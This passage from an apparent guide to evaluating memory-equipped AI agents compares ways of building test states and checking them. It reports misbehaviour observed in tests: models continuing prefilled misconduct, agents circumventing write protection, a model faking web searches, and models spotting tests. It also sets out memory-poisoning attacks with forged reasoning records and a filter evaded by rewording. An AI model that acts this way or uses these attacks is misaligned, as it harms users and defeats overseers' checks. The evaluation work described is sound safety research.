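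The fourth change is the hardest to make because transcripts of a model's own misconduct are scarce. Evaluators can get around this by provoking the misconduct. Khullar and colleagues hid malicious instructions in code and kept only the patches in which the model followed them. An evaluator could then remove the instructions and use such a patch as an earlier turn. The model would have written the bad code itself, but the transcript would no longer show why.

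Evaluators should also distinguish a model that only stops the misconduct from one that also reports it. If an assistant refuses the third refund without mentioning the first two, the shop still doesn't know about the lost money. Anthropic argues that continuation tests are useful partly because it matters whether models report and fix such problems in their context.

### Why use the method at all?

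Researchers start a model in the middle of misconduct mainly because ordinary runs provide too few serious cases to study. Anthropic reports that during internal use of Mythos Preview, automated monitoring found unauthorised transfers of confidential data in fewer than 0.0002% of the model's outputs.

A continuation test can also reveal differences that a clean start misses. Mythos Preview never compromised research on its own, so a clean-start test couldn't show any improvement between versions. The continuation rate fell from 12% to 7%, which suggests that something changed. Anthropic says it was disappointed by how susceptible the model was to these prefills, but believes the weakness is fairly narrow.

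Some agents do take over work they didn't start, as when a company replaces a model in the middle of a long job or several agents share one task. Menon and colleagues recommend monitoring the agents' context in such cases, because a model that is reliable by itself can inherit another's drift. For these uses, a transcript by a weaker model is a realistic starting point, and the agent would also recognise it as another model's work in practice. The test still has to match the company's handover. If the new agent normally receives a short summary and an order database, testing it with a full transcript written as if it had done everything itself could give the wrong rate of misconduct.

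## How can evaluators build states that an agent could have reached?

Evaluators usually want a state that the agent itself could have reached, except when one model takes over another's work. They can get closer to such a state by letting the agent or real users do more of the work that leads to it, but this takes longer and gives evaluators less control over what the state contains.

The quickest method is to skip all of this work and write the state into the prompt as fixed text. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), a study of how agents treat outdated memories, does this with both the stored memory and the current calendar entry. Each of its 300 base scenarios has one correct action, which the researchers confirmed by hand. They note that this setup tests how a model uses a memory it has been given, not a live retrieval loop.

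### Replaying past sessions through the write path

An evaluator with a log of old sessions can feed them to the memory system in order, with their original dates, and let it write records after each one. Yang and colleagues built their 48-session histories this way. The resulting store has the system's own wording, merged records and omissions. Building it requires one pass through the write path per session, and the evaluator can then copy the store for as many tests as needed.

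When a system doesn't allow copying, Meng and colleagues recreate the store by replaying the whole history in a separate session. But if a language model writes the records, two replays may leave different ones. For example, only one replay might keep the Friday deadline on the €500 refund rule. Before comparing two requests on two replayed stores, an evaluator should check that the relevant records match.

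The replies in the log still come from whichever assistant held the conversations. This may be a small problem for a shop that is upgrading its assistant, because the logs come from the previous version doing the same job. It is a bigger problem if the logs are public chats about documentaries.

### Letting the agent talk to a simulated user

In Microsoft's *Introducing STATE-Bench*, the agent holds its own conversations. The benchmark has 450 tasks in customer support, travel and shopping. For each task, the evaluator supplies a customer with a problem, rules for the model that plays the customer, and a database of orders, bookings or carts. The agent looks things up, asks questions and changes records, and the customer reveals information only when asked. A memory system can then learn from the agent's actual conversation and the changes it made to the database.

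The database is still injected at the start of each task, so its contents need the same care as a planted memory. The simulated customer also never goes beyond its rules. Microsoft reports that the simulator causes only about 1% of the variance in results, which makes the test repeatable but doesn't show that real customers behave like the simulated one.

*AgencyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, had people check its simulated user's feedback. Four experts wrote their own explanations of what an agent had failed to do in 50 runs, and four others compared these with the feedback. The average score was 4.69, apparently out of 5, so the feedback was accurate. However, it lists every unmet requirement with a reason, which few customers do.

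A live run also produces only one of the states an agent could reach. GPT-5.1 without memory succeeded on all five attempts for only about 30% of the travel tasks, though the tasks were identical each time. Five attempts at 450 tasks require 2,250 conversations, and every new agent needs its own set. Benchmarks such as *AMemGym*, which follow a user over many periods, need far more text per user.

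### Fixing the facts first and writing the messages afterwards

A simulated history is easier to check if the evaluator knows exactly what should be in it. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, therefore decides what happened to an invented user before any message exists:

1. A program generates a timeline of facts. Each fact has the dates between which it is true, a label for how quickly such facts change, and a source: a chat, an email the user sent or one the user received.
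2. Amazon's Nova Pro model turns each event into a chat session or an email.
3. A checker confirms that every planned fact appears in the text. If one is missing, the model tries again, and after several failures the text stays in with a warning.
4. Templates turn the facts into questions, so the answer key doesn't depend on the wording of the messages.
5. Another model reads all the messages and tries to answer. Questions it gets wrong are left out.

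The benchmark has 383 questions, 275 about 14 users with short histories and 108 about six users followed for nine weeks. In one round of the final check, 215 of 220 questions passed. The other five were about facts that appeared only in someone else's email, which the checking model did not treat as true. Spencer excluded them, but an evaluator studying false refund rules might want to keep such questions, because the same caution keeps an assistant from accepting a customer's claim that the limit is €500.

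Evaluators who know the facts in advance can also measure how the write path changes them. Spencer compared two write paths on 11 users. The better one stored 84.5% of the facts correctly and the other 74.6%. Questions about missing or distorted facts failed 24.2% of the time, against 1.6% for facts stored correctly. The same model judged both the records and the answers, so the link between storage errors and failed questions may be weaker than it looks. Some of the storage errors would be hard to invent. In one case, the system filed a permanent allergy in a field for current health, where a passing cold later replaced it.

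The length of the history changed which memory system did best. After three weeks, a system that keeps a summary of limited size answered 81.2% of questions correctly, and one that keeps everything in a graph answered 75.9%. After nine weeks, the summary system had dropped its oldest material and scored 78.4%, while the graph system scored 90.4%. The comparison covered only six users, but a three-week state is a risky substitute for a nine-week one.

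The original study took 34,076 model calls, including about 15,000 to judge answers and 12,700 to generate them. The main gap is that the checker looks for missing facts but not invented ones, and the final check found one case of invented content. The tested agent also can't influence the chats, because they are finished before it reads them. Another benchmark, *MemDerive* (2026), recomputes the correct answers as the history grows, which would help with questions such as how much the shop has refunded this month.

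### Placing content once and letting the agent find it

An evaluator can put the €500 limit on a help page, run ordinary tasks, and use logs to check whether the agent stores the limit in memory and whether it affects later actions. *MemoryDojo* does this with text in a tool result.

The memory system determines what form a record takes, which can affect whether a claim is later presented as fact. Spencer planted a misleading email among the ordinary messages of each of 14 users. The graph system stores such content as a claim attributed to a named person, and its answers never presented a planted claim as fact. Two systems that reduce everything to plain statements each presented the claims from two of the 14 emails as fact. These numbers are too small to rank the systems. But an evaluator who writes "Refunds up to €500 need no approval" into memory has removed the words "a customer claims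 that", which the graph system would have kept.

The main drawback is the number of sessions required. Suppose the assistant opens the help page in 10% of sessions and stores the limit in 5% of those. Collecting 100 stored records then takes about 100 / (0.10 × 0.05) = 20,000 sessions. If users ask questions that send the assistant to the page every time, it takes about 2,000, but evaluators can no longer measure how often the assistant finds the page by itself.

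### Changing a valid state and checking the change

Meng and colleagues borrow fuzzing, a software testing method that runs a program on many altered inputs to see what breaks. Their tool, U-Fuzz, looks for cases in which the memory is correct but the agent uses it wrongly. It starts from a saved memory store and a question, then changes one of the two. In the experiments, the stores come from the conversations in LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S.

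The table shows the six kinds of change, with examples adapted to the shop.

| Change | Example | U-Fuzz runs the case only if | It counts a failure if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | "What is the refund limit for lamps?" becomes "Lamps: what's the refund limit?" | The subject, detail, time and answer stay the same | The agent loses the answer or the record behind it |
| Ask about something else | "Lamps" becomes "chairs" | Only that part changes, and memory holds the answer | The agent doesn't switch to the new record |
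| Ask about something absent | "Lamps" becomes "carpets" | The history contains no answer | The agent gives a factual answer anyway |
| Update a fact | The limit rises from €100 to €150 | The new value concerns the same fact, and the system treats it as current | The search misses the new record or ranks the old one above it |
| Delete a fact | Remove the €100 rule | The record existed before and is gone or inactive afterwards | The agent still retrieves or uses it |
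| Change something unrelated | Add "Customer prefers email" | The records behind the question stay the same | The answer or its supporting record changes |

All these checks happen before the test, and none uses the agent's search results or answer. Otherwise, U-Fuzz might record a fact as absent only because the agent failed to find it. A language model may help phrase a question, but it doesn't choose what to change. A second model can reject a reworded question but can't approve one by itself. When a product hides its memory, U-Fuzz accepts a change only if an operation log or a memory-management page shows it. U-Fuzz never asks the agent whether it remembers the new fact, because the test evaluates the agent's memory.

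U-Fuzz runs the original and the changed case on separate copies, so neither test can write to the other's memory. It keeps changes that lead to new records or new search rankings and uses them as starting points for the next round. It doesn't use failures to guide the search.

The next table gives the number of different failures found, averaged over three runs. The first number in each cell is for 8,000 tests on LoCoMo, and the second is for 4,000 on LongMemEval-S. "Best alternative" is the best of three search methods that don't come from U-Fuzz.

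| Memory system | Random changes | Best alternative | U-Fuzz, questions only | U-Fuzz, memory only | Full U-Fuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 12.7 / 9.3 | 27.7 / 26.0 | 33.0 / 31.3 | 27.0 / 28.7 | 45.3 / 40.3 |
| A-Mem | 21.7 / 16.0 | 35.7 / 39.3 | 57.0 / 48.0 | 48.3 / 45.3 | 73.3 / 66.3 |
| Graphiti | 18.7 / 17.3 | 30.3 / 32.0 | 39.7 / 36.7 | 51.3 / 42.7 | 62.0 / 53.0 |
| MemOS | 15.0 / 12.7 | 30.0 / 29.0 | 41.3 / 35.7 | 27.3 / 26.0 | 53.7 / 42.7 |

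On LoCoMo, U-Fuzz found a new failure every 109 to 177 tests, while random changes needed 369 to 630. Reaching more of the memory doesn't fully explain this difference. With Mem0, a method designed only to reach new records retrieved 59% of all records at least once and found 27.7 failures, while U-Fuzz retrieved 62% and found 45.3.

These numbers are not failure rates, because U-Fuzz searches for failures and counts each distinct one once. The test budget also covers only cases that passed the checks, and Meng and colleagues don't report how many were rejected. Some of the failures may be harmless, because an update counts as a failure if the memory search ranks the old value above the new one, even if the agent reads the dates and answers correctly. This could inflate the counts for systems that keep old facts on purpose, such as Graphiti. In a separate test that used only final answers,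 with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, U-Fuzz still found more failures than random changes or a language model choosing freely.

The checks make sure that the evaluator knows the right answer, but they don't ensure that the state would ever occur. An update from €100 to €5 million would pass because it changes the same fact to a value of the right type. U-Fuzz also uses a system's direct update command when one exists, so updates can bypass the write path. An evaluator who wants reachable states should send the change as a new message and choose values that a supervisor could plausibly set.

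### Regenerating the next reply in real conversations

Developers with users can start from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI samples recent ChatGPT conversations at random, removes identifying information, cuts each conversation off after a user message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Automated graders then count misbehaviour in the new replies. OpenAI called an earlier version of this method, published in 2025, "production evaluations".

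Evaluators can check this method's forecasts against later traffic, which is rare among the methods in this section. The researchers studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the software after the model's release. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions based on a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before were right in 7 of 13. Forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

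Overall, the simulation's forecasts were about as accurate as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

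Williams and colleagues then separated two possible sources of error by having GPT-5.4 continue both GPT-5.2's old conversations and its own. The difference between these results shows the effect of GPT-5.2's earlier replies. Comparing the results from GPT-5.4's own conversations with real use shows the effect of the testing software. The largest errors came mostly from the software, and without those errors the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for anyone who tests a model on its predecessor's conversations. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, so the result is little evidence about giving one company's model a history written by another's.

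The simulated conversations also looked like real use to the model. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of the runs in each traditional evaluation.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because an unreleased model can't be allowed to act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tool results, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. Without further help for that simulator, a judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the day of the session, examples of past tool results and read-only network services. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the two endings apart. For an agent with memory, the evaluator would also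 need a copy of the memory store from that day.

According to OpenAI, evaluators need to set up the method's infrastructure only once and can then reuse the conversations and graders. Outsiders lack the private logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

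Simulations can still miss rare states. If a state occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10% chance of including it. A large shop may have enough real cases in its logs. If it handles 10 million sessions a year and a wrong refund rule enters memory in one of every 10,000, a year of logs would contain about 1,000 such sessions, and the evaluator could start from those.

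### Branching from saved points in a run

A single reply may not be enough to show whether an agent takes a forbidden step, so some evaluators continue a real session beyond one reply. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, use 100 public coding sessions between real users and Claude Code. For each session, a language model picks a natural stopping point. Another model, the auditor, then writes up to three more exchanges, including the user's messages and the tool results, and steers them towards a prepared situation. In one such situation, the tested model must edit a file but finds it write-protected.

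A saved starting point lets the evaluator change one condition while keeping the earlier history the same. Without an explicit rule, the three models that Lim and Neo tested got round the write protection in 87% to 94% of cases. Lim and Neo then restarted from the same 100 points with an added project rule that forbids this. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, while Kimi K3 still did it in 13 cases. The rule is the most likely reason for the change, since everything before each saved point was identical.

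A judge shown one of these continued sessions beside a separate real one picked the continued session as real 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits that the auditor invented entirely. The comparison between continued and original sessions uses only ten sessions. The judge also read the real opening along with the invented ending, so the ending might not pass as real by itself.

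Claude wrote the openings, but none of the tested models was a Claude model, and Lim and Neo didn't measure whether the models noticed. An evaluator can avoid this mismatch by first running the tested agent and saving its context window, memory store and environment after every turn, so that each saved state comes from the agent's own history.

One run can supply many branches, but they aren't independent tests. If each run supplies m branches and ρ is the correlation between results from the same run, n branches are worth only about

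n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent tests. With ten runs, 50 branches from each and a correlation of 0.2, 500 branches are worth about 46. More runs with fewer branches would tell the evaluator more.

### Searching for inputs that lead to a rare state

Evaluators can also use branching to look for a rare state without planting it. Petri can go back and try another message, which can produce a sequence of inputs that did lead the agent to the state. But without a record of the failed attempts, the evaluator can't tell how unusual that sequence is. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) removes the option to go back, partly so that nobody has to choose which branch to score.

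An auditor's findings also depend on its materials, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), so a failed search is weak evidence that an agent could not reach a state. A company can improve the search by starting from incidents that have already happened. OpenAI built adversarial tests from failures it had seen in long-running agents, and reports that better performance on these tests led to safer behaviour in use.

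Engineers who study rare breakdowns have a method that finds the state and keeps track of its probability. It is called multilevel splitting, and it divides the path into steps. Suppose the wrong refund rule arises in three:

1. A supervisor announces a temporary exception (1 session in 100).
2. The write path drops the deadline (1 time in 10).
3. A later merge drops the restriction to faulty lamps (1 time in 10).

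The evaluator runs 10,000 sessions and saves the roughly 100 that contain an exception. The evaluator then runs the write path ten times from each of these, which gives about 100 records without a deadline, and continues each of those ten times, which gives about 100 stores with the bare €500 rule. This takes 12,000 runs in total, whereas getting 100 such stores naturally would take about a million sessions. The estimated probability is still 1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 10,000.

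This works only if the evaluator can name the steps in advance. The final 100 states will also resemble each other because many share the same early sessions. The first step depends on how often the simulated supervisor announces an exception, and that rate should come from the shop's real records.

### Removing signs of a test

Even a reachable state can look artificial. The simplest precaution is to let the tested model write any text attributed to it, since unfamiliar style is one sign of a prefill. The evaluator should also compare the exact input the model receives with one from real use, to catch stray tags.

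Surface edits have a limited effect on realism. *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* reports modest gains from editing scenarios that Claude 3.7 Sonnet easily recognised as tests, and attributes the limit to deeper features of style and structure. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* automates such edits. A classifier scores how realistic a prompt looks to the model, and a language model rewrites the prompt without changing its meaning. On 371 role-play items, this raised the average realism score by 30%.

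Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adds a realism classifier to the auditing tool. The classifier checks each of the auditor's moves before the tested model sees it and sends the move back for a rewrite if it seems implausible. Anthropic also revised the scenario instructions by hand, adding specific names and background, removing phrases that suggested nobody was watching, and making the chances to misbehave less obvious and introducing them later.

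Claude models voiced suspicion of a test 21.7% less often with the new instructions alone, 37.2% less often with the classifier alone, and 47.3% less often with both. These are median relative reductions, so a 47.3% reduction would take a model from mentioning a test in 20% of runs to about 10.5%. Anthropic expects unspoken suspicion to fall too but has no firm evidence of how much.

The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, probably because they missed the better-hidden opportunities. Lim and Neo had the same problem when they left a colleague's password where the agent might find it, because some agents never ran a command that would have revealed it. A more natural test can therefore make an agent look safer without changing how it behaves when tempted. Evaluators should count how often the agent noticed the opportunity. The realism filter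 is off by default in the current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, so users have to turn it on.

Real materials help more than filtering in some settings. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. In tests that tempted the model to cheat on a programming task, a judge mistook the audit for the real session 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6% without these materials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in both versions, so the less realistic one had not given a misleading picture of how often it cheated.

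Adding the same materials to a scenario about avoiding shutdown left the score near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised the score to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. The task itself seems to have been the main obstacle, as with the sabotage scenarios.

### The refund rule built in three ways

Suppose an evaluator wants the assistant to hold the wrong €500 rule, which began as the supervisor's temporary exception during the lamp recall. The records below are invented but follow the write-path behaviour described earlier.

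| | Written by hand | Recall conversation replayed | Live sessions with a help page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main record | "Refunds up to €500 need no approval" | "Lamp refunds up to €500 OK without manager" | "€500 limit, no manager needed (help page, recall)" |
| Source and date | Missing unless the evaluator adds them | Supervisor, date of the conversation | Help page, date the assistant read it |
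| Original €100 rule | Still there, in conflict | Perhaps merged with the new one | Perhaps replaced after several refunds |
| Related records | None | Notes from the same conversation | "€180 refunded, lamp, no approval" and similar notes |
| How often the bare rule results | Always | Rarely, since most replays keep a restriction | Rarely, and perhaps only after weeks |

A customer now asks for €300 back for a chair. With the first record, the assistant has a clear permission and a conflicting rule. With the second, it may stop because the record says "lamp". With the third, it may notice the word "recall" and check the page, or it may conclude from several earlier payments that the refund is normal. The same request could get three different answers, and only the second and third tests would show how the assistant came to hold the rule.

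The evaluator can combine the methods. If the deadline and the restriction to lamps each disappear independently in one replay out of ten, replaying the recall conversation 1,000 times might produce ten stores with the bare rule in the assistant's own words. The evaluator can then use copies of those stores in hundreds of tests.

### Comparing the methods

The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence above. "Realism" means how closely the state is likely to resemble one from real use, and "control" means how easily the evaluator can produce a particular state and change one thing at a time.

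| Method | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the record by hand | Low, unless copied from a real record | Very high | Very low |
| Replay sessions through the write path | Good for records, weaker for the assistant's replies | High for the history, lower for the records | Low, one write pass per session |
| Live sessions with a simulated user | Good for the agent's actions, uncertain for the user's | Medium | High, new conversations for every agent |
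| Facts first, then messages | Medium, since another model writes the chats | High, with a known answer key | Medium to set up, then reusable |
| Content placed once | High after the agent finds it | Low | High if the agent seldom finds or stores it |
| Change a valid state and check it (U-Fuzz) | Medium, since a valid change may still be implausible | Very high | Thousands of tests per memory system |
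| Regenerate replies in real conversations | High for chats, lower with tools | Low for rare states | High at first, then low, but needs logs |
| Branch from saved points | High if the agent made the run itself | High after the saved point | Medium, many tests per run |
| Search for a rare state | High if the inputs are plausible | Medium | High, but far below waiting |
| Match style and filter the auditor | Improves the other methods, can't rescue an implausible task | Doesn't change it much, but the agent may miss the cue | Low to medium |

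## When is an injected state good enough, and how can an evaluator check?

Letting an agent reach a rare state by itself can take thousands of sessions, and some claims don't require it. For example, if an attacker can edit the shop assistant's memory, a record the evaluator writes by hand reproduces what the assistant would face. For other claims, an evaluator can measure how much injection changes the result by comparing a sample of injected states with states the assistant reached itself.

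### Four claims that injection can support

The rates in this table are invented.

| Reason for injecting | Claim the test can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can write to memory | "If someone with this access plants this record, the assistant pays out wrongly in 40% of sessions" | How often anyone gets that access |
| The evaluator is diagnosing one component | "With the right facts in front of it, the assistant answers 85% of questions correctly" | Whether it would store and find those facts |
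| The evaluator wants to know if a failure is possible | "In at least one state, the assistant pays out wrongly" | How often this happens, and whether the state occurs in use |
| The developer has fixed a known failure | "In the state that used to cause wrong payouts, the rate is now below 6%" | Whether the fix works in similar states |

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam et al., 2026) studies attackers with write access to an agent's memory, such as an insider, someone who controls a compromised plugin, or another user of a shared memory store. The attacker forges records of the agent's own reasoning so that a safety check appears to have already taken place. An attack counts as successful only if the agent skips the check with the forged records but behaves safely on the same task with an empty memory. Attacks succeeded in all 50 runs with each of three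 models on an agent that imports hospital records, in 52% of runs on a question-answering agent, and in 48% on a shopping agent.

Writing directly to memory is the right design here, provided the planted record contains only what the attacker could write. The forged records carry labels naming the agent as their source and marking them as verified. An insider with access to the database could set both labels, but a plugin might have to use an interface that fills in the source automatically. The rest of the memory should still resemble ordinary use. Karamchandani and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation doesn't capture the variety of records an agent writes over time. The 100% rate might fall in a fuller memory, as the rates in *MemoryDojo* did.

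An evaluator who injects a state for diagnosis doesn't have to show that an agent could reach it. Cheng and colleagues, for example, measured an upper bound with perfect memory. That bound assumes that the supplied facts are at least as useful as anything the assistant would have remembered. The assumption is reasonable for multiple-choice questions that depend on two personal facts, but less so for a long coding task, where the assistant's own notes on a failed attempt may help more than a list of facts.

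One failure is enough to show that failure is possible. Similarly, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of agent research, that a single completed run can show that something is feasible, but not how often it works. If the claim is about ordinary use, the evaluator also has to show that the assistant could reach the state. A test with no failures supports much less, because a different state might still cause one.

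The best place to retest a fix is the exact state that caused the failure. Karamchandani and colleagues built SENTINEL, a filter that checks records before they enter memory. With the filter in place, the attack on the hospital agent failed in all 50 runs with each model. But the filter looks partly for phrases from the researchers' own attack templates. In a preliminary test, an attacker who knew these patterns reworded the records, and the filter gave no significant protection. The original runs therefore show that the fix works in the original state, but a claim about this kind of attack in general needs tests in new states.

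To retest a filter like this, the evaluator also has to inject the record before the filter. And a fix can appear to work because the agent no longer does anything. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The tasks it passed were deliberately impossible, so leaving everything unchanged counted as success. A retest of the refund assistant should therefore include refunds that it ought to pay.

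### Does an injected test give an upper limit on risk?

The result of an injected test may not be a safe upper limit on the real rate. It seems like one because the test skips the steps at which the assistant might have dropped the incorrect rule or failed to find it, so the real rate should be lower.

Let r be the share of sessions in ordinary use that start in the state, f_use the failure rate in those sessions, and f_test the failure rate in the test. The test gives an upper limit on failures from this state if

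r × f_use ≤ f_test

If the assistant reacts the same way to both versions of the state, f_use equals f_test, and the limit always holds because r can't exceed 1. Zou and colleagues' comparison of edited records and full runs came close to this case.

If the real state is more persuasive than the injected one, the upper limit may fail, depending on r, the share of real sessions that start with the wrong rule. Suppose the assistant pays out wrongly in 30% of test sessions but would do so in 50% of real sessions that start with the wrong rule. If r is 5%, the real rate is 2.5%, well below the 30% limit, but if r is 80%, the real rate is 40%, which is above it.

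The limit is therefore safest but least informative for rare states. If one session in 10,000 starts with the wrong rule, the real rate in this example is 0.005%, so a limit of 30% doesn't help the finance department. The evaluator also has to count r correctly. A rule that enters memory once in 10,000 sessions and stays there for the next 200 affects about 2% of sessions.

Real states can be more persuasive because, as the *MemoryDojo* runs suggested, later records can support a wrong rule. Karamchandani and colleagues plant three forged records, then add others that cite the earlier ones as precedent. They report that the first three alone sometimes work but are unreliable against some defences, such as A-MemGuard, which looks for records that deviate from the majority. They say A-MemGuard can stop attacks that plant few records, but it didn't lower their own attack's 100% success rate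 on the hospital agent. An evaluator who tests A-MemGuard with one planted record could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent is protected.

A missing source can have the same effect, as with the models in Leong's study that returned to the attacker's document. The limit can also fail if the model recognises that the state was injected and behaves better as a result, as may have happened with the misconduct transcripts that Claude Opus 4.5 disowned.

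Even a correct limit covers only the state tested. A test of the €500 rule gives no limit on the wrong payouts that the shortened record "refunds need approval" can cause. The units also have to match, because a rate per request differs from a rate per customer. If the assistant pays out wrongly in 10% of requests, independently each time, a customer who makes 20 requests has an 88% chance of at least one wrong payout.

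### Comparing injected states with states the agent reached

The most direct check is to build the same kind of state in both ways and run the same tasks from each:

1. Decide which claim the test should support and how large a difference would matter.
2. Let the assistant reach the state through interaction. Save its memory store, context window and environment, whatever wording it used for the rule.
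3. Give each saved state an injected partner. Take the same store as it was before the rule arrived and add the evaluator's usual record.
4. Send the same requests to both, in random order, restoring a fresh copy before each run.
5. For every run, note whether retrieval returned the rule, whether the assistant relied on it, and whether it paid out.

Evaluators also need to check that the copies are restored correctly. The STAGE-Claw benchmark rebuilds each test environment twice from a clean start and compares snapshots of its files, calendars, reminders, notes and email (*STAGE-Claw*, 2026). Matching snapshots show that the starting state is repeatable, but not that it is realistic. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports that in one benchmark, 19 of 24 tasks with exploitable shortcuts had problems with hidden state or the evaluation software. It recommends, among other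 things, preventing one trial from reusing another's state.

The next table shows an invented result for the refund assistant, with one run per store.

| | Injected | Reached by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stores tested | 356 | 356 |
| Retrieval returned the rule | 320 (90%) | 160 (45%) |
| Wrong payout once retrieved | 43 of 320 (13%) | 21 of 160 (13%) |
| Wrong payout in all runs | 12% | 6% |

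The injected test doubles the overall rate, and the whole difference comes from retrieval. Perhaps the evaluator's sentence matches refund requests better than the assistant's own notes do. The evaluator can keep the finding about how the assistant reacts to the rule and correct only the retrieval rate, or rewrite the record in the assistant's style and repeat the test. But the two 13% rates come from fairly small groups, so the true rates could differ by up to about six points.

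Comparing only the totals would have hidden the cause, and equal totals can also hide differences in why an agent fails. When Cheng and colleagues used feedback to improve an assistant's memory instructions, two kinds of feedback led to the same memory score. With full feedback, the assistant failed to store the necessary facts in 26.3% of cases and failed to use facts it knew in 13.6%. With feedback that contained only the questions, the rates were 29.1% and 11.0%. If an injected state and a real one differed in this way, their totals would match even though the agent's failures had different causes, and the totals might not match on other tasks.

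### How many runs does this take?

To tell two failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart, with average p̄, each condition needs about

n = (1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 6% from 12% takes about 356 runs per condition, or 712 in total. Telling 40% from 60% takes only 97 per condition, but telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,320. The formula treats the two groups as independent. If paired stores tend to give the same result, analyzing the pairs that disagree may require fewer runs.

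A pilot with 50 runs per condition can still detect large errors. If the true rate is 6% and the injected rate is about 27%, the pilot has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

These numbers are for independent runs, but runs from the same store tend to agree, like the branches described earlier. With ten runs from each store and a correlation of 0.2 between runs from the same store, the comparison needs 2.8 times as many runs, or about 1,000 runs from 100 stores in each condition. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, argue for explicit statistical models of benchmark results. The models they discuss include generalised linear mixed models, which can account for several runs sharing a task or a store.

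Repeating runs from each store also helps an evaluator distinguish the store's effect from chance. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes tests of 14 models, with five runs per task, in which the same agent often got different results under identical conditions. If the assistant pays out in all five runs from some stores and in none from the others, something in the stores probably causes the difference. Chance plays a larger part if it pays out once or twice from every store.

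Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that the injected state is a good substitute. If the observed rate is 9% in both conditions, with 356 runs each, the true difference could still be about four percentage points in either direction. If the true rates are equal, an evaluator needs about 1,560 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of showing that the difference is less than three points.

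A test without any failures also leaves some risk. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If there are no failures in 50 runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 6%, and if there are none in 300, it is 1%. Karamchandani and colleagues give 7.1% for their 50 runs because they use a different, two-sided interval. They also report no successful attacks on the shopping agent with the filter, but give an upper limit of 11.4%. Their method would give that limit for 30 runs, although they state that every result comes from 50.

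Getting enough states through interaction is often the hardest part. If one ordinary session in 10,000 produces the bare €500 rule, collecting 356 examples would take about 3.6 million sessions. The evaluator could search for the state with the methods described earlier, or run the comparison on a more common error, such as "refunds need approval". Good agreement on the common error makes it more plausible that injection also works for the rare one, but doesn't prove it.

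### Cheaper checks

Before running hundreds of comparisons, an evaluator can test whether a classifier can tell the two kinds of state apart. The evaluator trains it on half the stores and tests it on the other half, using only the text and metadata that reach the model. Accuracy near 50% is encouraging, although a better classifier might still tell them apart. If accuracy is high, the evaluator can look at which features the classifier relies on to see what to correct.

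SENTINEL is in effect such a classifier. It accepted all 326 ordinary records the researchers gave it but stopped the forged ones in the hospital tests. One sign of forgery was having three or more stock phrases, since forged records tended to have that many and ordinary records usually had at most two. Yet without SENTINEL, the attack succeeded in every hospital run. A classifier can therefore find a difference that doesn't protect the agent, so high accuracy is a reason to investigate but doesn't by itself invalidate a test.

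An even easier check is to ask the model which records it wrote. The evaluator has to include the model's real records as a control, because models sometimes deny writing text that they wrote, as some did in the prefill studies.

An evaluator can also quickly check an injected state by changing its format. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents often cope with technical faults such as timeouts but fail when someone rewords an instruction. They recommend testing with rephrased prompts, altered data formats and reordered fields. An evaluator could store the €500 rule as a sentence, as a labelled amount and as a dated note. If the assistant pays out wrongly in 10% of runs with one format and 40% with another, neither rate measures the effect of the wrong rule in general. The evaluator then needs to know which format the assistant's write path produces.

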